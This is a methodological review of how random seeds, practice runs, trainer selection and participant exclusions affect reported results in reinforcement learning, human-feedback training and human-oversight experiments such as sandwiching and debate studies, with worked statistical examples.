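Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, raise the same objection, and they average all the scores because they want to know which algorithms work reliably. Their main argument is that most laboratories probably lack the resources to produce a trustworthy ranking.

To test this, they needed to know each algorithm's true performance, so they chose algorithms and tasks that run quickly. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic small tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, and treated the results as the true values. Then they drew smaller samples, like those a laboratory would collect, and checked whether the bootstrap intervals contained the true values. They concluded that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. Identifying the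 best algorithm could take hundreds of runs, or thousands when they weighted the tasks so that no algorithm could come first merely because the selection suited it.

This is compatible with the finding that ten runs are enough for a sound interval, because the two groups set different tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all the algorithms to be right at once, which is harder but necessary for a full ranking. They also found that identifying the best algorithm takes far fewer runs when it is clearly ahead than when several perform similarly. Leaderboards of similar algorithms may therefore need thousands of seeds, but that is a poor reason to reject a paper that reports one large improvement.

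Jordan and colleagues propose that researchers spend more of their effort on scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their example, they put agents in a small grid of four rooms and tested whether different ways of encouraging exploration improve behavior everywhere or only in the places an agent often visits. Starting the agent in rarely visited places improved its behavior across the whole grid, which a ranking of algorithms would not have shown.

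Such tests were already fairly common. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, 51 included one, while 131 included a benchmark. I think the proposal is sound, but it doesn't get rid of the seed problem. The four-room experiment used 100 runs per method, which was feasible because the world was tiny. The researchers concede that scientific tests aren't always easier to analyze, and a researcher can also choose which test to report.

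### Language models since 2025

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Usually, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Chance affects the results during training, which again depends on a seed, and during testing, because the finished model generates its words partly at random. Its score can therefore change each time researchers give it the same test.

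In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each to study this second kind of luck. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems each worth more than three percentage points, the same model's score could vary by as much as 15 points. Running one model on a different computer cluster changed its score by up to 8 points.

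They then retested published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten tests on the smaller problem sets. Many of the models were built on the same small DeepSeek model, which averaged 28.7% on AIME'24. Of these, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9%, although its developers had reported large gains for the Open-RS models, and DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%. Given the spread between tests, the standard error of each difference from the base model is about 2.5 points, so Open-RS1's gain is indistinguishable from zero, while DeepScaleR's is more than three standard errors. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with robust gains across the tests.

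Reinforcement learning did produce real improvements in models that had not already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, for example from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust small gains on 30 problems, but not to conclude that the training does nothing.

A published gain can also be too large because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracy that recent papers reported for their models before training with official or standardized figures, and found that some papers had understated it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when the models before and after training got the same prompts and number of attempts. For one model, STILL-3,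 the reported and standardized scores on AIME'24 differed by 7.87 points. Tu and colleagues caution that some of these gaps reflect different ways of scoring, and they still consider reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards effective.

Retesting a released model, however often, can't show whether its developers would get an equally good one if they trained again. For that, somebody has to repeat the training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few processors, gives a rule for the number of training runs each method needs:

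n ≈ 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between training runs, not between repeated tests of one finished model, and Δ is the improvement the researcher hopes to detect. The two constants correspond to a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size Δ. In Verma's experiments σ was about 5 points, so detecting a gain of 5 points would take 16 runs per method, 3 points would take 44, and 2 points would take 99. Verma argues that most small gains in the literature were reported from too few runs to support them.

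Those counts don't apply everywhere, because σ varies widely. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with its own method and with an existing one, using the same three seeds for both, and reported all six results. The gains in average score across 14 benchmarks were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Runs of the same method differed by only about 0.3 points, so three seeds were enough to establish an improvement, though its size remains uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points).

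*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, reports three fine-tuning runs of the same model with identical settings except for the random seed. The scores differed between runs by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers had tested, but the proportion of reasoning written in Greek was the same every time. A single training run can therefore be enough to measure some properties of a model while providing almost no evidence about others.

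Many papers still put a single run in the main table and the repeats in an appendix. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) does this and labels the main results as single-run measurements. Its appendix reports an average gain of 3.51 points over three runs on the tests the method was meant to improve, and a loss of 2.04 points on another benchmark. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports two runs of one configuration and marks which one appears in the main table. The two runs differ by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on one. Readers can therefore check whether the choice of run affects the conclusions, which they could not do with an unexplained "top five".

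### From seeds to people

A human trainer adds another source of variation. Much of the advice about seeds still applies, but adding trainers takes far more time than adding seeds. Jordan and colleagues used 334,000 runs for one algorithm on one task. At half an hour per session, that many runs would take a single trainer more than 80 years of full-time work.

Extra seeds are nevertheless a poor substitute for extra people. If P trainers each give feedback once and the laboratory runs its algorithm K times on each person's feedback, then

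variance of the overall average = (variance between people)/P + (variance between seeds)/(P × K)

Suppose results have a standard deviation of 10 points between trainers and 10 points between seeds for the same trainer. Ten trainers with one run each then give a standard error of 4.5 points. Running 100 seeds per trainer reduces it to 3.2, and so does recruiting ten more trainers with one run each. More seeds can't reduce the error that comes from sampling only ten trainers. A laboratory with five runs from each of ten trainers therefore can't treat them as 50 independent results, and a bootstrap should resample the trainers, keeping each person's runs together.

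The interquartile mean needs even more care when it is taken over human trainers. It would discard the quarter who did worst, who may include everyone who couldn't teach the agent anything, so it would be a poor basis for a claim about typical users.

Replaying recorded feedback with a new seed works well for some methods and badly for others. If an annotator compared two fixed video clips, the judgment still applies to those clips when a new agent learns from it. In a TAMER experiment, the trainer reacted to what the agent did at that moment. With a new seed, the agent would have acted differently and the trainer would have pressed different keys, so a faithful repeat requires a person to train the new agent live.

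Researchers can start two algorithms from the same seed and, between runs, erase everything an agent has learned, but a human trainer who tries both methods brings practice and fatigue from the first session to the second. Having half the trainers start with each method balances a general practice effect. It doesn't help if experience with one method prepares people for the other better than the reverse. In that case, only the first sessions give a clean comparison, with half as much data.

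## Which trainers and sessions are reported in studies of human feedback

Trainers improve with practice, so researchers must decide whether to include a person's first attempts in the results. The researchers who ran the 2009 TAMER experiments left them out, and several later research groups did the same. Researchers must also choose whose sessions to report, and in some studies they trained the agents themselves.

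### How a TAMER agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the methods that companies now use to train language models, lists TAMER as one of the first similar approaches. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested it on two games. To predict the trainer's feedback, the agent describes each possible action a in a situation s by a list of numbers f(s, a), called features. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

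Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer then presses a key, which counts as a positive or negative number h, the agent corrects its weights in proportion to its error:

w ← w + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × f(s, a)

The step size α is small so that one key press doesn't overturn everything the agent has learned. Suppose the agent drops a Tetris piece where it predicts feedback of 0.2, and the trainer gives +1. The error is 0.8, so the weights shift and the agent predicts higher feedback for similar placements. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, since the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied. The agent doesn't learn from the game's score, which the researchers use only to measure the result.

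In Tetris the agent acts less than once per second, so a person can judge each placement. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to roll back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one of them. The agent there acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can react, so it divides the credit for each key press among the roughly three actions it took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. A trainer with slow or irregular reactions will sometimes reward the wrong actions, which is one reason practice can help.

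### Practice runs

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and 19 train Mountain Car agents. Each Tetris trainer practiced for two runs, and only the third was reported. Each Mountain Car trainer trained three agents for 20 episodes each (an episode is one attempt to reach the top), and the main results combine the second and third agents. Knox and Stone state both rules and applied them to every trainer, however well the practice went, so neither rule selects runs by their outcome. But they don't explain why they dropped two runs in Tetris and one in Mountain Car, or say whether they decided this before seeing the data.

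There is a good case for leaving out practice. Every new agent starts from nothing, and a person still getting used to the keys reveals little about how fast an agent can learn from a competent teacher. Leaving out practice is also at least consistent with the treatment of the competing program, Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the game's own score. Knox and Stone tuned it for 50 or more rounds, varying one setting at a time and keeping the best value, and its learning curve leaves out all of that tuning.

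The case is weaker when the claim is about the cost of training. Knox and Stone motivate their method by noting that trials can be expensive, for example when a self-driving car learns by crashing. A crash during practice costs as much as a crash afterwards. In the first five episodes of Mountain Car, the TAMER agents did better than the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for 20 episodes. After that the two performed about equally, so TAMER stayed ahead in total reward. But someone who wanted only one trained agent would first have practiced for 20 episodes, and by then the Sarsa(λ) agent would be doing just as well.

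For someone who trains many agents, practice hardly matters. If practice takes P minutes, a training session takes T minutes and a person trains m agents, the human time per agent is

T + P/m

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of features with a deep neural network, so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen. Nine people first played two games, then practiced giving feedback for ten minutes. They could ask questions during the practice, and the researchers did not record it. The researchers then reset the agent and recorded a 15-minute training session. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own scores after seven minutes and an expert player's score after 15.

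Including the practice session, a person needs 25 minutes to train one agent, or an average of 16 minutes per agent to train ten. The abstract's figure of 15 minutes is correct for the feedback the agent learned from, but a newcomer would need longer, and the figure leaves out the time a computer spent preparing part of the network on images from random play. Nobody recorded the practice sessions, so readers can't check how well people did without practice. Knox and Stone did keep scores from the first Mountain Car runs, since they used all three runs to rank the trainers, and they could have plotted the beginners' results as a separate curve.

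Deep COACH, the system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of training. According to a footnote, each trial consisted of a warm-up run and then a reported run, with several hours between trials. The results therefore leave out half of the runs in these trials and the time they took. The 10 to 15 minutes is the time needed by a trainer who has just practised the same task, although the warm-up makes sense for comparing algorithms, because the trainer starts each reported run in similar form.

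### The best trainer and the typical one

Knox and Stone plotted the average for all 19 Mountain Car trainers, as well as for the best five and the worst five. Agents with the best trainers consistently did better than both versions of Sarsa(λ) in the study, while agents with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Choosing trainers by their results is harmless here because the graph shows both extremes and the overall average. But the gap between the best and worst groups overstates their difference in skill because of regression to the mean. If all 19 people were equally good, the best five results would still average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the worst five about 1.2 below it.

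Knox and Stone also claim that people without technical training can train these agents. Four of the Mountain Car trainers had no background in computer science, and they did at least as well as the other 15. This is encouraging, but four people is a small sample, and each had already done a practice run.

In Tetris, one agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which alone added about 90 lines to that game's average over nine trainers. Knox and Stone attribute the variation to the randomness of Tetris, because most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. Their table rightly gives the third game's average, 65.89 lines, as the peak, although the ninth game's average was higher.

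An average of 65.89 lines also does not show how many people fail. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) discusses a later experiment in which 27 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Eight of them, about three in ten, trained agents that could not clear ten lines per game, and many of those agents averaged less than one.

Warnell and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting all nine learning curves separately, each with the trainer's own bowling score. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, although nine trainers are too few to estimate how often this would happen in general. The researchers also tested two methods of spreading credit over past actions, one with nine people and the other with eight, and used the better one for the main results. They attribute the difference to trainers' tendency to wait until the pins had fallen before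 giving feedback. They tested no other methods because human feedback is hard to collect in large amounts.

### Two feedback models out of 19

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of combining a trainer's feedback with the game's reward, a family of methods called TAMER+RL. They used the feedback models of two of the 19 Mountain Car trainers: the best model and one near the middle of the ranking, which they took to be typical.

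One of Knox and Stone's eight methods would have looked like a success if they had used only the best trainer's model. This method gave the agent an extra option at every step, which was to do whatever the feedback model recommended. With the best trainer's model, it earned significantly more reward than learning from the game alone, but with the typical trainer's model it did much worse. Several other methods worked with both models. The most effective one gave a bonus to actions the trainer would probably approve of and gradually reduced that bonus to almost nothing.

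The researchers ran each combination at least 30 times, but every run reused the feedback of the same two people, so the error bars don't show how much trainers differ. The comparison also leaves out the episodes in the original training sessions, because the experiment starts after the trainer has finished. This omission is small, since each session had 20 episodes and each run had 500.

For most of the methods, Knox and Stone tried four to six values of an adjustable strength and reported the best. This probably inflated the results only slightly. If six values were equally good, the best of their six averages would be too high by about 1.27 standard errors. With 30 runs per average, that is 0.23 standard deviations of a single run.

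A reinforcement learning agent begins with some estimate of how much reward it will get. Knox and Stone's agents did not do especially well with optimistic estimates, so the two researchers tried pessimistic ones and made those the default in their discussion because the results were more positive. They made this choice after seeing the data, but they are open about it and show both sets of results. They also compare every method with ordinary Sarsa(λ) in its stronger, optimistic form. In a further test, they give Sarsa(λ) twice as many episodes, and almost all of the methods that had beaten it still finish ahead.

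They also have a plausible explanation. When the initial estimates are too high, trying an action can only lower its estimate, so steering an agent toward good actions makes those actions look worse than untried ones. But they arrived at this explanation by looking at the runs that had disappointed them, so it needs a test on another task, which they list as future work.

In the 2014 paper, Knox and Stone used the same 19 trainers' sessions a third time, taking only the third run from each trainer. The three papers thus select differently from one set of sessions: the second and third runs in 2009, two people's models in 2010, and everyone's third run in 2014. The last selection could hardly have misled readers, because the result was nearly uniform. Knox and Stone were testing whether agents should plan for the trainer's future approval or only for immediate approval. An agent that gave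 all future approval full weight performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, and the researchers plotted each model's results separately.

### Choosing the agent without a trainer

The apparent value of a trainer also depends on which agent without a trainer the researchers use for comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) asked people to advise a simulated robot arm that sorted objects by color and shape. Each person could choose up to 100 of the arm's early actions. Agents with human advice collected an average of 589.6 points of reward over all of training, 59% more than the average of 369.9 for agents that learned alone.

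Another graph in the paper shows three of the trainers as examples, with gains of 127%, 111% and 137%. These trainers were typical, as their agents averaged 598.5 points, within 2% of the average for all trainers. Their gains look larger because Moreira and colleagues calculated them against a single solo agent that collected only 266.1 points, 28% less than the average solo agent. Measured against the solo average, the gains were 63%, 52% and 70%. The paper includes all the numbers needed for this correction.

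Eleven people took part in that experiment, but the average covers ten agents, and Moreira and colleagues don't explain the difference. It can't change the conclusion, because the average gain would still be about 45% even if the missing agent had collected no reward.

Knox and Stone's 2009 Tetris comparison involved a similar choice. It lists a rival program as clearing five lines in the third game, against 65.89 for TAMER. According to a footnote, the rival's inventors had rejected another version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, because by the fifth game it had lost what it had learned, and it never recovered. Using the inventors' preferred version is fair, but the rejected version was the stronger opponent at the third game.

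### Authors as trainers

Even in the 2009 study, one claim rested on an author's own training. Knox and Stone wrote that a TAMER agent, unlike rival programs, does not lose its skill at Tetris with further training. The recruited trainers couldn't show this because they usually stopped once the agent was good enough. A footnote acknowledges that the evidence came from an author who kept going.

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) applied TAMER to a physical robot called Nexi. Knox was the only trainer. Using a remote control with one button for approval and another for disapproval, he taught the robot five ways of responding to an object on the floor, such as approaching it or turning away from it. The researchers wanted to show that TAMER could work on a physical robot, and that the same system could learn different behaviors when only the feedback changed.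 One trainer is enough to show both. Early in the paper, they note that using one trainer is a limitation and write that work with many trainers will be critical for establishing how general the findings are.

Experts are a sensible choice for training an unfinished system because its builders can recognize faults that would baffle a stranger. An expert also gives the method its best chance, so if the person who designed the algorithm can't train the robot, a newcomer probably can't either. But an expert's success doesn't show how many other people would succeed.

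Comparing two algorithms this way is riskier, because the trainer knows which one is expected to do better. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced Deep COACH's predecessor, COACH, which treats feedback as a judgment of whether an action is better or worse than the agent's usual behavior. One co-author trained a small wheeled robot with COACH and with TAMER. COACH learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. TAMER learned three and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. The researchers rightly call these results qualitative. The trainer used techniques suited to COACH, such as giving less praise as the robot improved, so TAMER's failures may partly reflect a poor match with this way of teaching.

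MacGlashan and colleagues report their trainer's success rate, but their explanation of how TAMER fails is better evidence. They first rewarded the robot for staying still near a ball by pressing the button many times in quick succession. Later they rewarded it for staying still with a single press, and the robot moved forward. This follows from TAMER's update rule. If the agent predicts feedback of 3 and receives 1, the error is −2, so a reward makes it less likely to repeat the action. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it doesn't depend on who trained the robot.

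For a claim about how ordinary people give feedback, the same researchers paid strangers online to train a virtual dog whose behavior was programmed in advance. In the last round every dog took the same mediocre route, but in earlier rounds some dogs had done worse, some the same, and some better. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that route was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad before, −18.3 from those whose dog had been mediocre all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. An author could not have served as a trainer in this study because it measured how the participants reacted.

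The trainers in the Deep COACH experiments were two of the paper's authors. Arumugam and colleagues write that their goal is "not to argue that most users would be successful", and leave tests with newcomers to future work. Few papers state the limits of their claim so plainly. The data show that a person can teach the agent two Minecraft tasks in a short session with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback.

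The data give weaker support to the paper's other claim, that Deep COACH outperforms COACH and Deep TAMER. The same two authors trained all three systems. They chose the settings through "prolonged but informal tuning" and used Deep COACH's learning rate for the other two systems. Readers cannot tell how many attempts this tuning took or which system benefited most. The authors pooled their results because both trainers performed similarly, so the confidence intervals describe variation among these two people's sessions. They do report Deep COACH's lapses, including late moments when the patrolling agent wandered through the middle of the room.

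### Sessions that failed

Knox and colleagues give a table of training times for Nexi's five behaviors, which range from 6.9 to 38.5 minutes and total 81 minutes. The table covers only successful sessions. The researchers describe the failures in the text and put videos of some of them online. The most common cause of failure was that the object on the floor had moved out of range of the tracking cameras and the trainer hadn't noticed, so he was judging the robot's response to an object it could no longer locate. In other sessions, the robot started moving some time after choosing an action, and the feedback went to the wrong action. The researchers added an alarm for lost objects and made each action last long enough for a person to see it.

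Unlike a power cut, these failures come from teaching by feedback itself. Other users would also have trouble telling what the robot perceives. Knox and colleagues treat the failures this way, and their account of what went wrong is probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone building a similar system.

After Knox and colleagues added the alarm, training succeeded for the remaining four behaviors in four consecutive sessions. The word "consecutive" is more informative than the table of times because it rules out unreported failures in between. If each session had only an even chance of success, four in a row would happen about 6% of the time. But the paper doesn't give the number of earlier failures, so readers can't calculate the success rate or total training time for the whole period. The last four behaviors also took much less time than the first. Knox and colleagues attribute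 this to the alarm, a better training strategy and an extra half day of experience, which is also missing from the table.

In online experiments, the researchers can't see why a session went badly. For the first online experiment in their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone recruited 50 people to teach a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze. They assigned ten people to each of five settings of the discount factor γ, which determines how much weight the robot gives to future approval. At γ = 0 only immediate approval counts, and at γ = 1 future approval counts as much as immediate approval. Everyone first watched instructions and had a practice session.

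The researchers excluded people who had taken part before, had incomplete records, had mistyped their identification code or had given feedback less than twice per 100 steps. This left 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 people in the five groups, from the lowest γ to the highest. Six of the eight exclusions came from the two groups with the highest γ, where the agents learned worst. The researchers regarded infrequent feedback as a failure to follow instructions, but it could also be a response to a robot that isn't learning, as with the inattentive trainers in the block-stacking example.

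Knox and Stone published the counts, so we can check whether the missing people could change the conclusion. Their p-values imply that all ten agents at γ = 0 reached the goal the maximum of five times, but only one of the seven at γ = 1 did (p = 0.0006). Under the least favorable assumption, that the three people missing from the γ = 1 group had all succeeded, the comparison would be ten out of ten against four out of ten, with a p-value of about 0.01, and the conclusion would still hold.

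In the next experiment, the researchers recruited 25 people per group and kept between 20 and 23. They also replaced one participant for not following instructions, and report doing this only in that experiment. Readers would not otherwise have known, because replacing a participant does not show in the final numbers.

### Live trainers in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies report clearly how many participants dropped out or were removed, and why. *InterPReT* (2026) recruited 39 people to teach an agent to drive around a track by demonstration. Four did not finish, for personal reasons or because of technical problems unrelated to the model. The researchers removed one more whose performance was more than three standard deviations from the mean, which left 34.

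Removing someone for an extreme performance is outcome-based selection or very close to it. The remaining 34 people averaged 49.3 with a standard deviation of 13.6, so the excluded person was at least 41 points from the average. If they were near that limit, putting them back would move the average by little more than a point. Even so, one person with a very different result is worth describing in a study of whether laypeople can teach an agent. Some participants couldn't reliably get around the track even after practicing, so they taught the agent one stretch of road at a time.

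*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares user-initiated and system-initiated feedback on a robot in virtual reality. Forty-eight people completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded four who gave no feedback. There was no feedback from them to analyze, but in a study of how to collect feedback, the share of participants who give none is also a result, and here it was one in twelve. The final groups had 23 people in the user-initiated condition and 21 in the system-initiated condition. If the original groups were equal in size, one excluded participant came from the first and three came from the second, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

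Many researchers use a program to simulate trainers instead of recruiting people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* calls the shortage of tests with real people alarming, because a method that works with simulated feedback may fail with inconsistent human feedback. The study's eight participants often gave different ratings to robot movements with similar scores, which the simulated raters did not do. The paper shows the ratings of four participants chosen at random. Choosing at random takes no extra effort and removes the suspicion that the examples were hand-picked.

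Real trainers also differ in ways that affect the agent. Ji and Chen write that agents trained with the earlier system GUIDE did much better when their trainers were stronger in certain cognitive skills. An average over a few trainers therefore depends heavily on who volunteers. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, eight of the ten experts knew the general method before the study. The experts gave 87% more comparisons with the new interface in the same time. Each expert's visit lasted about two hours, including 42 minutes of giving feedback.

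## Dropping participants from studies of human oversight

Experiments on oversight lose participants for the same reasons as experiments on training. Most oversight experiments compare judges under two conditions, such as with and without an AI system's help. The comparison can give a wrong result even if the researchers had a good reason for excluding each person.

### Three questions about an exclusion

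A reader can sort most exclusions by asking three questions. Did the researchers fix the exclusion rule before they saw the data? Does the rule depend on the outcome the study measures? Did they apply it before or after assigning participants to conditions (the versions of the experiment being compared)?

Preregistering an exclusion rule stops researchers from choosing a cutoff that suits their hypothesis, but the rule can still bias the results. If a laboratory announces in advance that it will drop every judge who gets fewer than half of the questions right, the judges' average score will be too high.

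Exclusion rules depend on the outcome to different degrees. Dropping judges for low accuracy selects directly on the outcome. Dropping them for finishing too quickly does so less directly, but hasty people tend to make more mistakes, so a minimum completion time will usually remove more wrong answers than right ones.

When a study compares two groups, the timing of an exclusion often matters most. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in knowledge, patience and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the condition or from chance. An entry test before assignment, like the screening that companies use for annotators, changes who the study is about but leaves the groups alike. After assignment, the condition can affect who remains. Suppose the aided judges have to read a long debate and the impatient ones give up, while the unaided judges have nothing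 to read and all stay. The study would then compare patient people who had help with a mix of patient and impatient people who didn't.

An exclusion rule can affect two groups differently even when it is the same for both. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. The researchers had preregistered that they would replace anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. People in the group with the arguments had more to read, so a hasty person could pass the two-minute limit in that group but fail it in the other. Because anyone removed is replaced, the final count is 192 however many people the rules removed.

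The experiment's main result was that people with the chatbot's help did worse than the chatbot alone (71% against 75%). These exclusions can hardly explain that result, because removing careless participants should have made the humans look better.

### What the missing judges could have done

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 judges to answer one question each, 100 with help and 100 without. All 100 unaided judges finish, and 60 answer correctly. Of the aided judges, 20 drop out, and 56 of the remaining 80 answer correctly. Among those who finish, accuracy is 60% without help and 70% with it, an apparent gain of 10 points.

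The researchers want to know the gain for all 100 aided judges, which depends on how the missing 20 would have answered.

| Missing judges who would have been right | Accuracy of all 100 aided judges | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 56% | −4 points |
| 4 of 20 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 of 20 (guessing among four answers) | 61% | +1 |
| 10 of 20 (guessing between two answers) | 66% | +6 |
| 14 of 20 (as accurate as those who stayed) | 70% | +10 |
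| 20 of 20 | 76% | +16 |

The apparent 10-point gain is correct only if the people who left would have been as accurate as those who stayed. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to a 16-point gain.

In general, if a share m of a group is missing and a share p of the rest are right, the accuracy of the whole group lies between

(1 − m) × p and (1 − m) × p + m

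These worst-case bounds are always m apart, and if both groups lose people, the two distances add. A study that loses 5% of each group therefore leaves a range of possible effects 10 percentage points wide, before accounting for chance. In the example, chance adds a standard error of about 7 points.

The extremes are usually implausible, so finding the break-even point is often more useful. Here the gain vanishes if only 4 of the missing 20 would have been right. On a two-choice question, guessing would get about 10 right, so some gain probably remains. On a four-choice question, guessing would get only about 5 right, so the gain could easily be zero.

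Worst-case bounds are especially pessimistic when each person answers many questions. In a later experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants spent weeks researching 48 questions each, and some had AI-written guidelines for checking an AI system's answers. Of the 70 people planned for the first wave, 67 finished. Participants with the guidelines got 72% right and those without got 74%, a small but statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. If all three missing people came from one group of 35, the worst-case bounds would be about 9 points wide, far more than the 2-point difference. But individual scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points, and three people who each scored 10 points away from their group's average would have moved that average by less than one point. A better reason to be cautious about the difference is that it did not recur in the second wave,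 after the researchers had changed the instructions and the pay.

### Two high scorers in a sandwiching experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether non-experts gain from a model's help on hard questions. Their design follows a proposal by Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical participants but less capable than experts. The participants, who stand in for future overseers, try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. Experts then check the answers, a check that future overseers would not have.

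This first experiment used published answer keys in place of the experts. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from a set called QuALITY. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with the model, then a different 100 alone.

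Bowman and colleagues published results for only four of the five people on each task. On the exam questions, the fifth person scored 84% unaided, while the others averaged 57%. On the stories, the fifth scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. The researchers explain that keeping these two people would probably have violated the premise of sandwiching, because both scored higher alone than the model did at its best. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

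| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| All five people, unaided (calculated) | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Four people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Leaving out the top scorer lowers the unaided baseline by 5.4 points on the exam questions and 8.1 on the stories. The measured gains from help are 18.2 and 28.2 points. The effect of restoring the fifth person depends on that person's aided score, a. For the exam questions,

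average gain = (4 × 18.2 + a − 84) / 5

If the model made no difference to this person, their aided score a is 84 and the average gain falls to 14.6 points. Even if the aided score were perfect, the average gain would be only 17.8 points, so the exclusion must have raised the measured gain. On the stories, the same two assumptions give average gains of 22.6 and 24.8 points instead of 28.2.

Excluding the fifth person does not explain the benefit of using the model. On the stories, the average gain would be positive even if that person had got every aided question wrong. On the exam questions, it would vanish only if that person had scored about 11% or less with the model, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The exclusion probably weakened the evidence for the paper's other main finding, that people with the model beat the model alone, because someone who scored 84% unaided would presumably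 have raised the aided average of 75.4%.

The paper's largest gain, from 50% to 86%, is less secure. It comes from pooling the four people's answers to the stories, with more weight given to confident answers. A confident fifth voter who was right 89% of the time would probably have raised the unaided vote well above 50%.

Researchers also introduce a small bias when they use the same scores to choose whom to exclude and to calculate the baseline. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so even if all five people had been equally able, dropping the highest scorer would have lowered the average by about 1.5 points. Here the leads of 27 and 40 points were much too large to be due to chance, so the two people really were better at the tasks.

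The researchers could have addressed most of the objection with a pretest, giving candidates a separate set of questions and admitting only those who scored below the model. They would then have fixed the rule in advance, and neither the aided nor the unaided results would have affected who took part. Instead, they excluded participants based on their unaided scores, which were the last data they collected.

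The selection effect that Bowman and colleagues call "real but unavoidable" is real, but a pretest could avoid it. A sandwiching experiment has to leave out people who know more than the model, but it doesn't have to identify them by the scores it reports. A pretest would not remove another limitation they mention, because a study without strong performers would still be less likely to find people whom the model doesn't help at all.

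The remaining participants' prior knowledge may matter more than the exclusion. In a reanalysis of the data, *Confirmation bias* found that people answering exam questions with the model were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond a single turn. This suggests that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so the gain could shrink as models improve. Excluding the most knowledgeable person reduces the contribution of prior knowledge to the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

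### Fifty-one debate judges from a pool of 68

Two earlier studies established the usual way of testing debate with human judges. As *Confirmation bias* describes, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in 2023, assigning the consultant the right answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In their debates, non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions.

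Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that such work overlooked judges' prior beliefs. They tested both methods on claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or skeptical views. Each judge marked a claim true or false, went through three rounds with one AI advisor or two opposing ones, and then answered again.

The researchers surveyed 650 people and shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent. After further filtering for thoroughness and completion time, they had 68 judges, half of them mainstream and half skeptical. They made these cuts before anybody had worked under either condition. The filtering selected judges who were more careful than the general public, which limits how far the results apply to typical people but doesn't favor debate over consultancy.

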